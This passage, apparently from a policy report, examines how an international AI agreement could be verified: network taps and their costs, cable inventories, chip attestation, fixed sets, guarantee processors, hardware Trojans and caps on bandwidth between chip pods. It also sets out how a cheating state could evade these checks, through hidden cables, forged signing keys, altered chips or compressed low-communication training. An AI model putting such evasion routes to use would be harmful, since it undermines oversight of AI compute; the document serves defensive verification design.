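Delay matters much less at the edge. A language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users are unlikely to notice a tap that adds another millisecond. Reliability is more of a concern. A pod loses its connection if an active tap fails, so the owner would want a spare. In Cankaya's example, a pod that sells 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million would lose $100,000 for every day offline.

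### What the taps would cost

Cankaya's edge estimate is for a site like xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 chips and cost about $9.3 billion. The equipment can handle 60 terabits per second, a hundred times the estimated user traffic. It consists of about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or just under 0.01% of the site's cost.

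Monitoring internal traffic costs more. A 256-chip pod can have 256 fibre links to other pods, with a combined capacity of 205 terabits per second. Recording all of that traffic is not feasible. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap at these speeds would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Cankaya instead proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to send light from one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. Keeping 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits per second. The parts would cost about $25,000, roughly half of it for the optical switch. The total is 0.2% of the pod's cost of about $12 million.

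This sampling suits a long training run, which sends gradients over the same links for weeks. A transfer that lasts a few seconds on one link would probably go unrecorded, because the switch connects each link for only 1/256 of the time.

The upper estimate of 1.5% is for taps deeper in the network, where the owner may have to replace multimode transceivers. The replacement alone costs about 1% of the cost of the data centre. Ordering suitable transceivers from the start adds only about 0.1%.

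Storage traffic is light enough to hash in full. At Cankaya's prices, the equipment would cost $35,000 to $60,000 per pod, or 0.3 to 0.5% of the pod's cost, and replacing transceivers would add about $40,000. An appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75% without the replacement, but the listed prices reach that range only with it. The equipment can handle 3 terabits per second per pod, about an eighth of what the storage links can carry, so the prover would have to avoid loading models onto every pod at once.

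These estimates cover only parts, not the physical security needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps. A few guards working around the clock for several years could easily cost more than all the edge equipment. The FPGA price may also be too low, since $5,000 buys an ordinary commercial device. If a version that satisfied the parties cost ten times as much, the edge taps would still come to less than 0.1% of the data centre's cost, but the storage taps would rise to between 1.4 and 2.8%.

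The estimates also assume that cheap hardware can hash traffic as fast as it arrives. Amodo Design tested this on a 400-gigabit link, using one server to generate traffic and another, with a 32-core processor, to hash it. Two families of hash function, SipHash and AES-GMAC, kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more. None of the functions tested kept up with 64-byte packets, of which a full link can carry 595 million per second. Both families use a secret key, and nobody can recompute their hashes without it, which is a problem if the prover is supposed to check the tap's output. BLAKE3, the only function tested that needs no key, didn't keep up until packets reached 9,000 bytes.

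Amodo Design also tried a programmable network card with built-in encryption hardware. It reached only 162 gigabits per second because every packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. They concluded that a large server can do the job, but that putting one on each of 10,000 or more links is unlikely to be acceptable, and that some schemes will need FPGAs or custom chips. They left the FPGA version for later work. Cankaya calculates that hashing and sorting 400 gigabits per second would take up less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. This is plausible, but it is based on published tests of the separate parts, and a test of a complete device would be better evidence. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a current pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips.

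The supply of optical switches could delay internal monitoring more than price does. Sampling needs one switch per pod, or about 59,000 for the 15 million H100-equivalent chips that Cankaya takes as the world's current stock. That stock may reach 100 million by 2027, which would require about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore recommends monitoring the edge first, adding storage taps within about a year, and extending sampling to the links between chips over several years.

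### One pod, cable by cable

Suppose an agreement allows a pod to answer users' requests but not to train models together with other pods. The pod has 32 servers and 256 chips, and the parties draw the boundary at a locked cage around its racks. Cables between the pod's own servers stay inside the cage, where the verifier accepts that it can't record them. Everything that crosses the cage needs an entry in the inventory, which might look like this:

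| Cable or port | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet uplink | Monitored with an active tap | Carries prompts, replies and job commands, at under 1 gigabit per second |
| Storage links | Monitored with splitters | Show which models the servers load |
| Management uplink | Monitored with its own active tap | Administrators need it when the main network fails |
| 256 fibre links to other pods | Removed | Serving users doesn't require them |
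| Unused network ports | Blocked with sealed plugs | Anyone could connect a cable later |
| USB, display and console ports | Blocked with sealed covers | A technician could attach a drive or a radio |
| Power cables | Left in place, with filters that block data signals | The pod can't run without them |

Removing the links to other pods makes the verifier's work much simpler, because there is no traffic on them to sample and inspectors can see at a glance that the sockets are empty. The prover can no longer switch the pod to training when few users are awake, but this matters little for a pod that serves users all day. Cankaya suggests an inference-only installation of this general kind as the first demonstration.

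Even with the cage in place, the prover could use a pod's 256 chips to adjust an existing model or train a smaller one without the gradients leaving the pod. But the training data would have to come in through a monitored link, and the new model would have to go out through one to be used elsewhere. Disks inside the servers weaken this protection, because a server could save the new model on them and use it to answer requests without the model leaving the pod. The inventory should therefore list the disks as well as the cables, and the verifier would still need to replay some of the replies.

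### How the map goes wrong

A complete inventory of the links at a large site would be enormous. The cloud company Lambda estimates that a 128,000-chip data centre has roughly 655,000 transceivers, which implies over 300,000 optical links if each link has a transceiver at both ends. A perimeter that few cables cross is valuable partly because people can check every cable that crosses it.

Shared switches are a common source of error. If the storage and Ethernet networks run through the same switches, an administrator can change a setting and send a model over a cable that the inventory lists as carrying only users' requests. The map would still show the cable's position correctly but would be wrong about what it carries. A second tap further along the route would expose the change, because data would appear in one record and be missing from the other. Separate switches for each network would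 prevent this rerouting. Cankaya considers a cable's position better evidence than packet labels, which the prover's own software writes.

A single 1-gigabit management port has over 300 times the capacity the prover needs to smuggle out 0.1% of the tokens from 100,000 chips, but these ports are easy to overlook because they are slow. Even power shelves have them, so inspectors should take the manufacturer's list of ports for each device and ask for a tap, a plug or an explanation for each port.

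An undeclared cable won't appear in any list, and the prover's switches can't be trusted to report it, so inspectors have to look for it, ideally before the walls are closed. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites during construction for hidden rooms and piping, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres. Once the site is running, a mismatch between activity and traffic may reveal the cable. If chips draw full power while the monitored links carry few requests, they are either doing declared work that needs little communication or receiving their instructions some other way. Replaying the declared work can help inspectors determine which.

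Even a perfect map soon goes out of date, because technicians replace faulty parts all the time. If 1% of Lambda's 655,000 transceivers failed each year, staff would unplug about 18 a day, and each repair is a chance to plug a cable into a different socket. When someone unplugs either end of a link, the light from that end disappears, and a receiver monitoring the link through a splitter will detect the loss. The verifier can compare these interruptions with the prover's repair log and send inspectors to any that don't match a logged repair. The sampling arrangement would miss most interruptions, since it monitors each link only 1/256 of the time. Adding a simple light sensor to every splitter would catch them without anyone having to read the data.

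## Letting the chip report or restrict its own connections

Inspectors could keep their map up to date more easily if the chips reported what they were connected to, or blocked connections that the agreement does not allow. Chip makers already sell some of the necessary features, mainly to protect customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

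### A signed statement from the chip

In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed statement of its identity and software. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (low-level control software) signed by the manufacturer. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed message containing its identity, a hash of its firmware and the random number, which shows that the message is not an old recording. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 has the fused keys and the firmware check, and a protected part of the server's main processor can verify the chip's reports.

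Such a report can establish that a device is a genuine NVIDIA chip with the latest security updates (Aarne, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*). NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the report to the code running in a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot access. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use these features to document how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's version, the hardware keys sign a record of the software present at the start and a temporary key, which then signs any code and data loaded later.

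An attestation identifies the chip but not what its cables connect to. Software in the protected area could log connections, and the attestation would show that this software was running. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner can run different software at other times. A verifier with valid attestations from Monday and Wednesday still needs other evidence about Tuesday. When they wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's early version covered only a single server, whereas a large training run uses thousands of chips.

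### Links that accept only known partners

Two chips, or the network cards attached to them, can use the same kind of key to check each other. They exchange certificates, each signs a random number from the other, and they agree on a temporary encryption key. Every packet then carries a short code computed with that key, and the receiver discards any packet with a wrong code. If a technician moves the cable to an undeclared machine, the link stops working because that machine has no accepted key.

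Much of the hardware for this exists. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card has built-in encryption and handles up to 800 gigabits per second. Amazon's Nitro system uses network cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart, but neither company designed its product to satisfy a foreign inspector.

A working link shows that the partner holds an accepted key, but not where the partner sends the data next. A server at the edge of the permitted group could forward everything through another port, so every port in the group needs the same restriction. A copied key would also let an undeclared machine pose as a declared one. Theft of the private key is as serious a problem here as it is for chips that attest to their own location, where Scher and Thiergart consider it the main security problem.

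Encrypting the links also makes network taps less useful unless the prover later hands over the keys. A prover that chooses its own keys could also hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two parties generate the keys together, each committing to a random number before seeing the other's.

### Fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed what they call a fixed set. As Ansari describes it, a chip could communicate at full speed with a selected group of authorised chips, and only slowly with anything else. The group could then answer users' requests but would be a poor partner in a conventional training run spread over many groups. (External equipment could impose a similar cap without any change to the chips.)

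A working version would need a signed list of members, protected memory to hold it, a check of each partner's identity, and a speed limit that the owner can't reset. Ansari rates the chip-level version as speculative, the lowest of four grades, because no existing chip has a built-in limit of this kind.

The effect of a bandwidth limit depends heavily on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group. One version, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would restrict communication outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. If that limit applied to each chip, a group of 256 could still send about 256 gigabytes per second. Sending the gradients of a copy of DeepSeek's R1 every ten seconds takes only about 134 gigabytes per second, so the limit would hardly slow it down. If the limit applied to the whole group, the same transfer would take 22 minutes.

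Either version would be less effective against training methods that communicate rarely. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari also found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without restricting other scientific computing.

When a failed chip is replaced, someone has to sign a new list that admits the replacement. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about one every eight days in a group of 256 chips, and some of these failures will require a new chip. Whoever can sign the new list can also sign a list of 10,000 chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, mentions fixed sets as a possible condition for exports, in which case the exporting side could keep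 the signing key. Rival states would probably have to require signatures from both sides.

### A second processor that controls the first

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) combines these functions in a separate device. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, starts from the premise that governments can impose safety rules only if they are sure that nobody could credibly flout them. In the design, a secure enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) places this processor between the chip and the outside world, where it can access all data and instructions going in and out.

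Petrie and Aarne call their strongest version an interlock. Data leaving the AI chip enters a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The processor could check the destination against a list, count the bytes, and compare the data with the declared job. It could then encrypt the data for the intended recipient or block the transfer. The verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip, because nothing the chip sends can bypass the processor. When the work is done, the processor signs a certificate that it met the rules, without revealing the model's details.

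The parties could change the rules later if enough of a named group of stakeholders approved. If they only want to check past behaviour, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough. If they want a guarantee about future behaviour, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in, because otherwise an owner who no longer cares about being caught could remove the processor.

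Designers could save time by building the guarantee processor into a replacement network card. A network card already sits on the path between servers and can read the AI chip's memory, and data-centre owners can buy one from another manufacturer, as Amazon does for its 72-chip NVIDIA racks. But NVLink traffic inside a rack doesn't pass through this card. The parties would have to either enclose the whole rack and accept that the card can't control what happens inside it, or find another way to cover NVLink.

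Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its data passes through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power use and does not control a link.

| Mechanism | What it shows about a chip's partners | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Nothing directly; it identifies the chip and its software | The other ends of the cables; periods without attested software | On sale |
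| Authenticated link | The partner holds an accepted key | Where the partner sends the data; copied keys | Main parts on sale |
| Fixed set | Fast links lead only to listed chips | What the group computes; slow transfers to outsiders | Proposal |
| FlexHEG interlock | Data leaving the enclosure goes only to permitted partners | Traffic inside the enclosure; flaws in the processor | Design |

### Whose key it is

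All four mechanisms depend on keys that the chip's manufacturer normally installs. Suppose the United States is the prover and China is the verifier. The American government could order NVIDIA to certify a key that is not inside any real chip. A program holding that key could then send valid-looking statements on behalf of a chip that was doing something else, and the Chinese inspectors could not tell that the statements were false.

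When China is the prover, the United States has less reason to doubt NVIDIA's keys, but China has to consider whether the chips contain a hidden way to read its data or switch them off, as its regulators did with NVIDIA's H20 in 2025. Chinese-made chips would create the same problem in reverse. Ansari expects many states to reject any scheme that gives one party the power to disable chips remotely. Requiring several governments to approve each command would spread that power, but wouldn't remove a spare key or function that the manufacturer had kept secret.

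A state could also attack the hardware after delivery. Researchers with physical access have repeatedly defeated commercial secure hardware, and NVIDIA does not claim that Confidential Computing can withstand sophisticated tampering.

### Changes made before the chip leaves the factory

Chip engineers call a hidden switch in a circuit a hardware backdoor or hardware Trojan. In a guarantee processor, it might reveal the signing key or let forbidden data through. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) finds this risk more common in the early stages of design and manufacture than later. Many people have the opportunity to make such a change, since a chip company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to ACM Queue, a computing magazine. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, often with little information about their security.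 Making the chips domestically doesn't solve the problem, because a domestic factory can have spies too, as one expert says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the existing countermeasures and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. The main techniques have different weaknesses. Cankaya and colleagues list the attacks that the study covers: a malicious licensed block, a change to the doping (the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves), and the replacement of the silicon inside a finished package.

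Reviewing the design can expose a malicious block if the reviewers have its source code, but it can't expose a change that someone makes later at the factory. Review is also slow. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) describes current methods as labour-intensive and surveys ways for language models to help, such as drafting test plans and material for formal proofs. NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* reports that systems like ChatGPT also make it easier for attackers to add hardware Trojans.

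Tests on finished chips often miss even accidental faults. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) estimates that, across all types of data-centre processor, defective chips pass factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. An attacker would design a Trojan to pass those tests, so the miss rate for deliberate changes is probably higher.

Laboratories can also take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the original layout. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample, and they may miss a change in doping because it can leave the visible pattern intact. The manufacturer also has to provide the layout, which is a trade secret. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) trains an image-recognition model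 on synthetic pictures made from distorted designs, so that the manufacturer can share the model with a laboratory it doesn't trust. The model traced circuits in real images better than one trained on the few real examples available. But the laboratory still needs the original layout to decide whether those circuits are the right ones. Baker and colleagues also say that checking a scanned layout against the code used to produce it is an open problem.

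Custody records are meant to guard against chips being replaced after manufacture. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* bases them on an electronic identity for each chip, which everyone who handles the chip signs when passing it on. Laboratories can also look for damage that suggests someone has opened and resealed the package. Custody records do not cover what the factory did.

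Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks by neutral bodies, with the strictest reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most harm. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* is more optimistic and argues that a verifiable supply chain is within reach because researchers already have many of the pieces. That may be true for a company protecting itself from criminals, but between rival states, the objection to a neutral supplier of taps also applies to a neutral laboratory.

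### Inspecting the design and the factory together

The parties could try to do the checking jointly, which would be easier if the inspected part were small. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, while Ansari describes one proposed security block, for switching off unlicensed chips, that needs fewer than 40,000. A processor that only checked destinations and counted bytes might also be fairly simple. Petrie and Aarne think a processor that rechecked the AI chip's calculations should ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, which would make it far more complex than anything the nuclear laboratories managed to agree on.

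Both parties would first need the full source of the design. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are possible starting points. Experts from both sides would then follow the conversion of the source into a factory layout, because design software or a licensed block could add something to the design. Inspectors would also have to watch the factory during production. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests visits or a continuous presence at chip plants, partly to confirm that they build the agreed mechanisms into every chip. For the United States and China, this could mean Chinese inspectors at TSMC in Taiwan and American inspectors in Chinese factories, where both might see other customers' secrets.

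Each chip would also have to generate its own key internally and never release it, and both parties would have to sign the chip's certificate. Otherwise the manufacturer's government could still certify a fake chip.

Finally, each party would select finished chips at random and take them apart in its own laboratory. Suppose a prover wants to defeat a fixed set so that it can train a model across pods. Two unrestricted chips in each 256-chip pod could carry R1's gradients at 800 gigabits per second each, so the prover would have to alter about 0.8% of its chips. By the same formula as for random checks of records, taking apart 300 chips would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At about $46,500 per chip, the all-inclusive price at xAI's Colossus 1 site, the destroyed chips would cost around $14 million, or 0.15% of the site's price. The 90% chance depends on the laboratory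 recognising every altered chip it examines, which nobody can yet guarantee.

The parties would have to repeat the process for each new design. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to reduce the work. The parties could use an FPGA, whose regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. Its owner can also vary the configuration so that an attacker doesn't know in advance which part of the silicon to alter. Alternatively, the parties could install guarantee processors from three manufacturers and follow the majority, although one compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the AI chip.

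### Better evidence, but years away

Baker and colleagues expect built-in mechanisms to leave the smallest margin of error of any approach they studied. A mechanism inside the chip can use data from memory and NVLink that is very hard to tap from outside. It also works automatically and can block a forbidden connection instead of leaving a record for someone to check months later.

Companies have their own reasons to pay for this technology. Aarne argues that verifiable data centres would earn customers' trust, help AI companies prove to regulators that they meet security rules, and make it safer to run models abroad. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, reports that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Commercial demand could spread the basic technology before any treaty exists. But Google is checking chips it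 owns, and a treaty would need mechanisms that still work when the chips' owner tries to defeat them.

The biggest disadvantage is the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that newer chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous generation useless for frontier development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the changeover would finish between 2030 and 2034. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years assumes that companies keep buying chips at the present rate, so an agreement that slowed their purchases would keep the unmodified chips relevant for longer. Outdated chips could still run models for users.

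Retrofitting would be faster. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But an added device is easier to disconnect than one inside the silicon, so it would depend more on the enclosure.

Fixing a flaw discovered after installation could be very expensive, and a much bigger job than replacing a faulty tap on a cable. Firmware updates can correct some mistakes, but Jason Blocklove, a chip-security researcher at NYU Tandon, points out that nobody can repair a manufactured chip without replacing components. The same applies if someone breaks an encryption method built into the circuits. Since all chips of one generation share a design, a single flaw could undermine the evidence from every site at once. The parties would then have to replace the chips or keep using a check they knew was broken.

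For these reasons Cankaya designs around existing chips and never relies on hardware signing keys as the only defence. Attestation could still be a useful supplement. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining it with tamper-evident equipment, extra sensors and intelligence work until better hardware is available. A prover that forged its chips' statements would then have to make them match traffic recorded by equipment outside its control.

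## Capping the data rate between groups of chips

Equipment outside the chips can restrict traffic as well as record it. Under an interconnect limit, the parties cap how fast groups of AI chips (pods) may exchange data. Unlike inference, conventional training depends on fast links between pods. An inspector can therefore largely rule out a big training run by finding that every cable leaving a pod is too slow to carry gradients. Nobody has to read the traffic, so the prover can encrypt all of it.

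The idea developed from the fixed set, but it places the restriction in the network equipment, so it works with chips that are already installed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser version, in which the parties cap the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them and can adjust the cap later. Limiting bandwidth also makes model weights slower to steal, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that the AI company Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures. At 1 megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take three months.

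### A switch with two settings

Scher and Thiergart propose pods of 128 NVIDIA H100 chips with fast connections inside each pod. Special equipment would control each pod's links to everything else, with a physical switch to allow either about 1 megabit per second or the usual 400 gigabits per second. They aim to make large training runs take about 100 times longer, so that a two-month run would last more than 16 years, but they don't expect to make such runs impossible.

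Inspectors would check that the equipment is in place, its switch is in the slow position and nobody has altered the connections. They would also monitor the suppliers, in case a cable arrives already modified to carry more data. A hidden radio could bypass the equipment, so Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The inspections would be regular and random, with cameras running in between, but the proposal sets no interval. The cameras probably matter more than the inspections, because in one hour at the fast setting a single link could carry the gradients of a 70-billion-weight model about 1,300 times.

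As with a fixed set, the limit has to apply to the whole pod, because 256 fibre links at 1 megabit per second each would carry 256 megabits per second in total.

A permanent cap would also make the pod useless for inference, because loading the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow the fast setting occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. A prover could use the fast periods to exchange gradients, but at the pace of Llama's training it would have to train for almost 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 or so that researchers have tried. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on. The equipment could also keep the outgoing data rate low, since loading a model only moves data into the pod.

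### Where the 1 megabit comes from

The gradients of a model with 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending them once takes

1,120 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 2.8 seconds

1,120,000 megabits ÷ 1 megabit per second = 1,120,000 seconds, or about 13 days

This calculation assumes the pod has one link, but a real pod can use hundreds at once and finish in a small fraction of a second. It also leaves out the combined gradients the pod must receive, although most links can send and receive at the same time. Its biggest omission is that a cheating prover would send less data. The prover could compress the gradients and exchange them less often, and it could also continue training during the transfer.

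Scher and Thiergart allow for this in choosing their cap. In the training of Llama 3.1, each pod produced about 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, which requires 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. They estimate that the same pod needs at most 85 kilobytes per second to answer users (40,000 tokens at 17 bits each), which is about 1.5 million times less. They then suppose that a cheating prover compresses the gradients 100-fold and exchanges them 100 times less often, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. A cap of about 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second would slow even that run by a factor of 100. They offer this number as an illustration, and setting a real limit would require information from AI companies about how they train and serve models.

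A prover could also put different layers of one model in different pods, which is called pipeline parallelism. The pods would then exchange activations, which are much smaller than a full set of gradients but still thousands of numbers for each token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the cap would let through activations for 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

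### A trial on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin made their traffic measurements while testing a small version of the system, which assumes that the monitor covers every link. They used four A100s, NVIDIA chips from 2020, in two servers rented from Microsoft's Azure and joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet cable. A program on each server counted the bytes and packets it sent and received, and a database collected the counts every 15 seconds and raised an alarm when traffic passed a threshold.

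In their procedure, the verifier first proposes a cap of 1 to 10 megabits per second, which the prover can contest if its work needs more. The prover then installs the verifier's monitoring software and vouches for the readings, and the verifier checks the reports.

The researchers tested the system with jobs that a treaty might forbid and jobs it would allow. The forbidden jobs were further training of two language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and a smaller Mixtral model built from specialised parts. The permitted jobs were running a 70-billion-weight Llama model that wrote replies of up to 1,024 tokens, an image generator and a video generator. The researchers had worried that image and video generation might exceed the cap, but both stayed below 1 megabyte per second. Video needed so much computation that the servers communicated less often.

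Two alarms separated the jobs, one for traffic above 1 megabyte per second and one for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The study concludes that a hard cap at 1 megabyte per second would prevent the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. That cap is 8 megabits per second, eight times as high as Scher and Thiergart's.

The run with 500 steps between exchanges used DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a training method from Google DeepMind. Its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second set off the alarm, but nothing was done to hide them. The ordinary run sent 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second, which took roughly 80 minutes. If the DiLoCo run took as long and spread its 100 gigabytes evenly, it would have needed further compression by a factor of about 36 to stay under the hourly threshold. Researchers have already achieved more compression than that.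 However, a real pod is much faster than two A100s, so it would finish its steps sooner and have more data to send.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the prover could easily fake the results, because the software runs on the prover's own machines. They present this approach as a first step that a company could take voluntarily and that would take its engineers only a couple of weeks. A physical cap would not depend on the prover's readings. They report that Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits the data rate of each tray of chips with a programmable network card, though such a card is itself a complex processor that somebody has to trust.

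### Training methods that need less communication

The main objection to interconnect limits is that training may soon fit under them. The data rate that each pod needs is roughly

rate = (N × b) ÷ (H × t)

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bits sent per weight, *H* is the number of steps between exchanges and *t* is the length of a step in seconds. Conventional training has *b* = 16 and *H* = 1. Researchers have been lowering *b* and raising *H*, mostly to save money on networks.

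DiLoCo raises *H*. Each copy trains alone for *H* steps and then sends the change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient. Google's latest version splits the model into 24 pieces and sends one piece at each step while the chips continue working. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. For a model of 5 billion weights, the lowest requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is 30 megabits per second, with the chips computing half the time. This is 30 times Scher and Thiergart's cap, and the model is far smaller than those a treaty would aim to stop.

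Google had less success lowering *b*. Reducing each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but going down to 2 bits raised it by 32%. A method called SparseLoCo avoids this problem. Each copy sends only its largest changes and stores the rest to add to the next exchange, which delays most of the information instead of losing it. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) found almost no loss from using 2 bits this way.

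Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They exchanged results every 30 steps. From every block of 4,096 values, each participant sent 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, so *b* was about 0.22. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, from 2023. The model is seven times larger than the internet-trained models that Ansari cites.

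The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, pausing for 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of work. The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues give do not fit a pause this short. One upload was about 2 gigabytes, which would take almost two and a half minutes at the stated 110 megabits per second, so the real connections were probably faster.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what slow links would cost a developer who trains secretly at many small sites. Each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, and the developer has about two years to perform 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the estimated total for OpenAI's GPT-4. The table lists these costs alongside the time needed to send the 70-billion-weight model's gradients once.

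| Link speed | Uncompressed gradients | Compressed as for Covenant-72B | Hardware cost in Rahman's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 2.8 seconds | 0.04 seconds | About $10 million (one large site) |
| 1 gigabit | 19 minutes | 15 seconds | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits | 3.1 hours | 2.6 minutes | $30.7 million |
| 10 megabits | 31 hours | 26 minutes | $2.79 billion |
| 1 megabit | 13 days | 4.3 hours | No estimate |

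The cost rises steeply somewhere below 30 megabits per second, which suggests that a cap of 1 to 10 megabits per second is in the right range. Rahman nevertheless considers bandwidth caps infeasible because a government can't stop hidden sites from buying ordinary internet connections, but that objection doesn't apply to a declared pod whose cables inspectors can examine. The estimates are uncertain at this scale, since Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies.

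### How much margin is left

By this formula, Covenant-72B's settings reduce the data about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step, less than the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Under the 1-megabit cap, those settings would still make a Llama 3.1 training run nearly 500 times slower. If the same compression worked with 500 steps between exchanges, the slowdown would fall to about 29-fold, and the two-month run would take almost five years.

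A five-year run is probably still too long. A run of more than about two years would be pointless, even with the slower technical progress that Rahman expects under a strict treaty, because a later run with better methods would overtake it. But the cheating prover would need only a further speedup of two or three times, and could get some of that by processing more data in each step. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's looser cap, the same run would finish in about seven months without any further speedup.

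This calculation combines the best result for each technique, and nobody has shown that the techniques work together on a model of this size. In tests that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model with 1.1 billion weights learned slightly less well with 125 steps between exchanges and noticeably less well with 500. Llama 3.1 is also a favourable case for the cheater because it uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek's R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, which reduces the computation per token, but it still has to exchange changes to all its weights. The cap would therefore hinder it about 18 times as much as a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token.

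*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies agree exactly after an exchange, which makes slow or unreliable links less of a problem. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) weakens the argument about pipeline parallelism, because its method of compressing activations could keep chips busy more than 97% of the time on links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. But the model had only 512 million weights, and even the slowest of those links is 100 times faster than the proposed cap.

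Scher and Thiergart reply that distributed training is unlikely to close the whole gap between gradients and tokens, but they accept that the parties may have to lower the cap over time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds it unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest conventional runs. Ansari warns that continued progress could make frontier training hard to detect physically within a decade. For declared pods, the evidence so far favours the proposers, but the margin is much smaller than the original factor of 1.5 million suggests.

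The parties could also reduce the memory in each pod. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a memory limit for small clusters that nobody monitors, and the same reasoning applies here. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, whereas inference needs one or two. A pod of 256 H100s has about 20 terabytes, enough to train a model of R1's size, which would need about 11. A pod of 64 has 5 terabytes, enough to run the model but not to train a whole copy in the usual way. Smaller pods serve users less efficiently, and the parties would have to lower the cap in proportion to pod size, because otherwise each chip would get more bandwidth.

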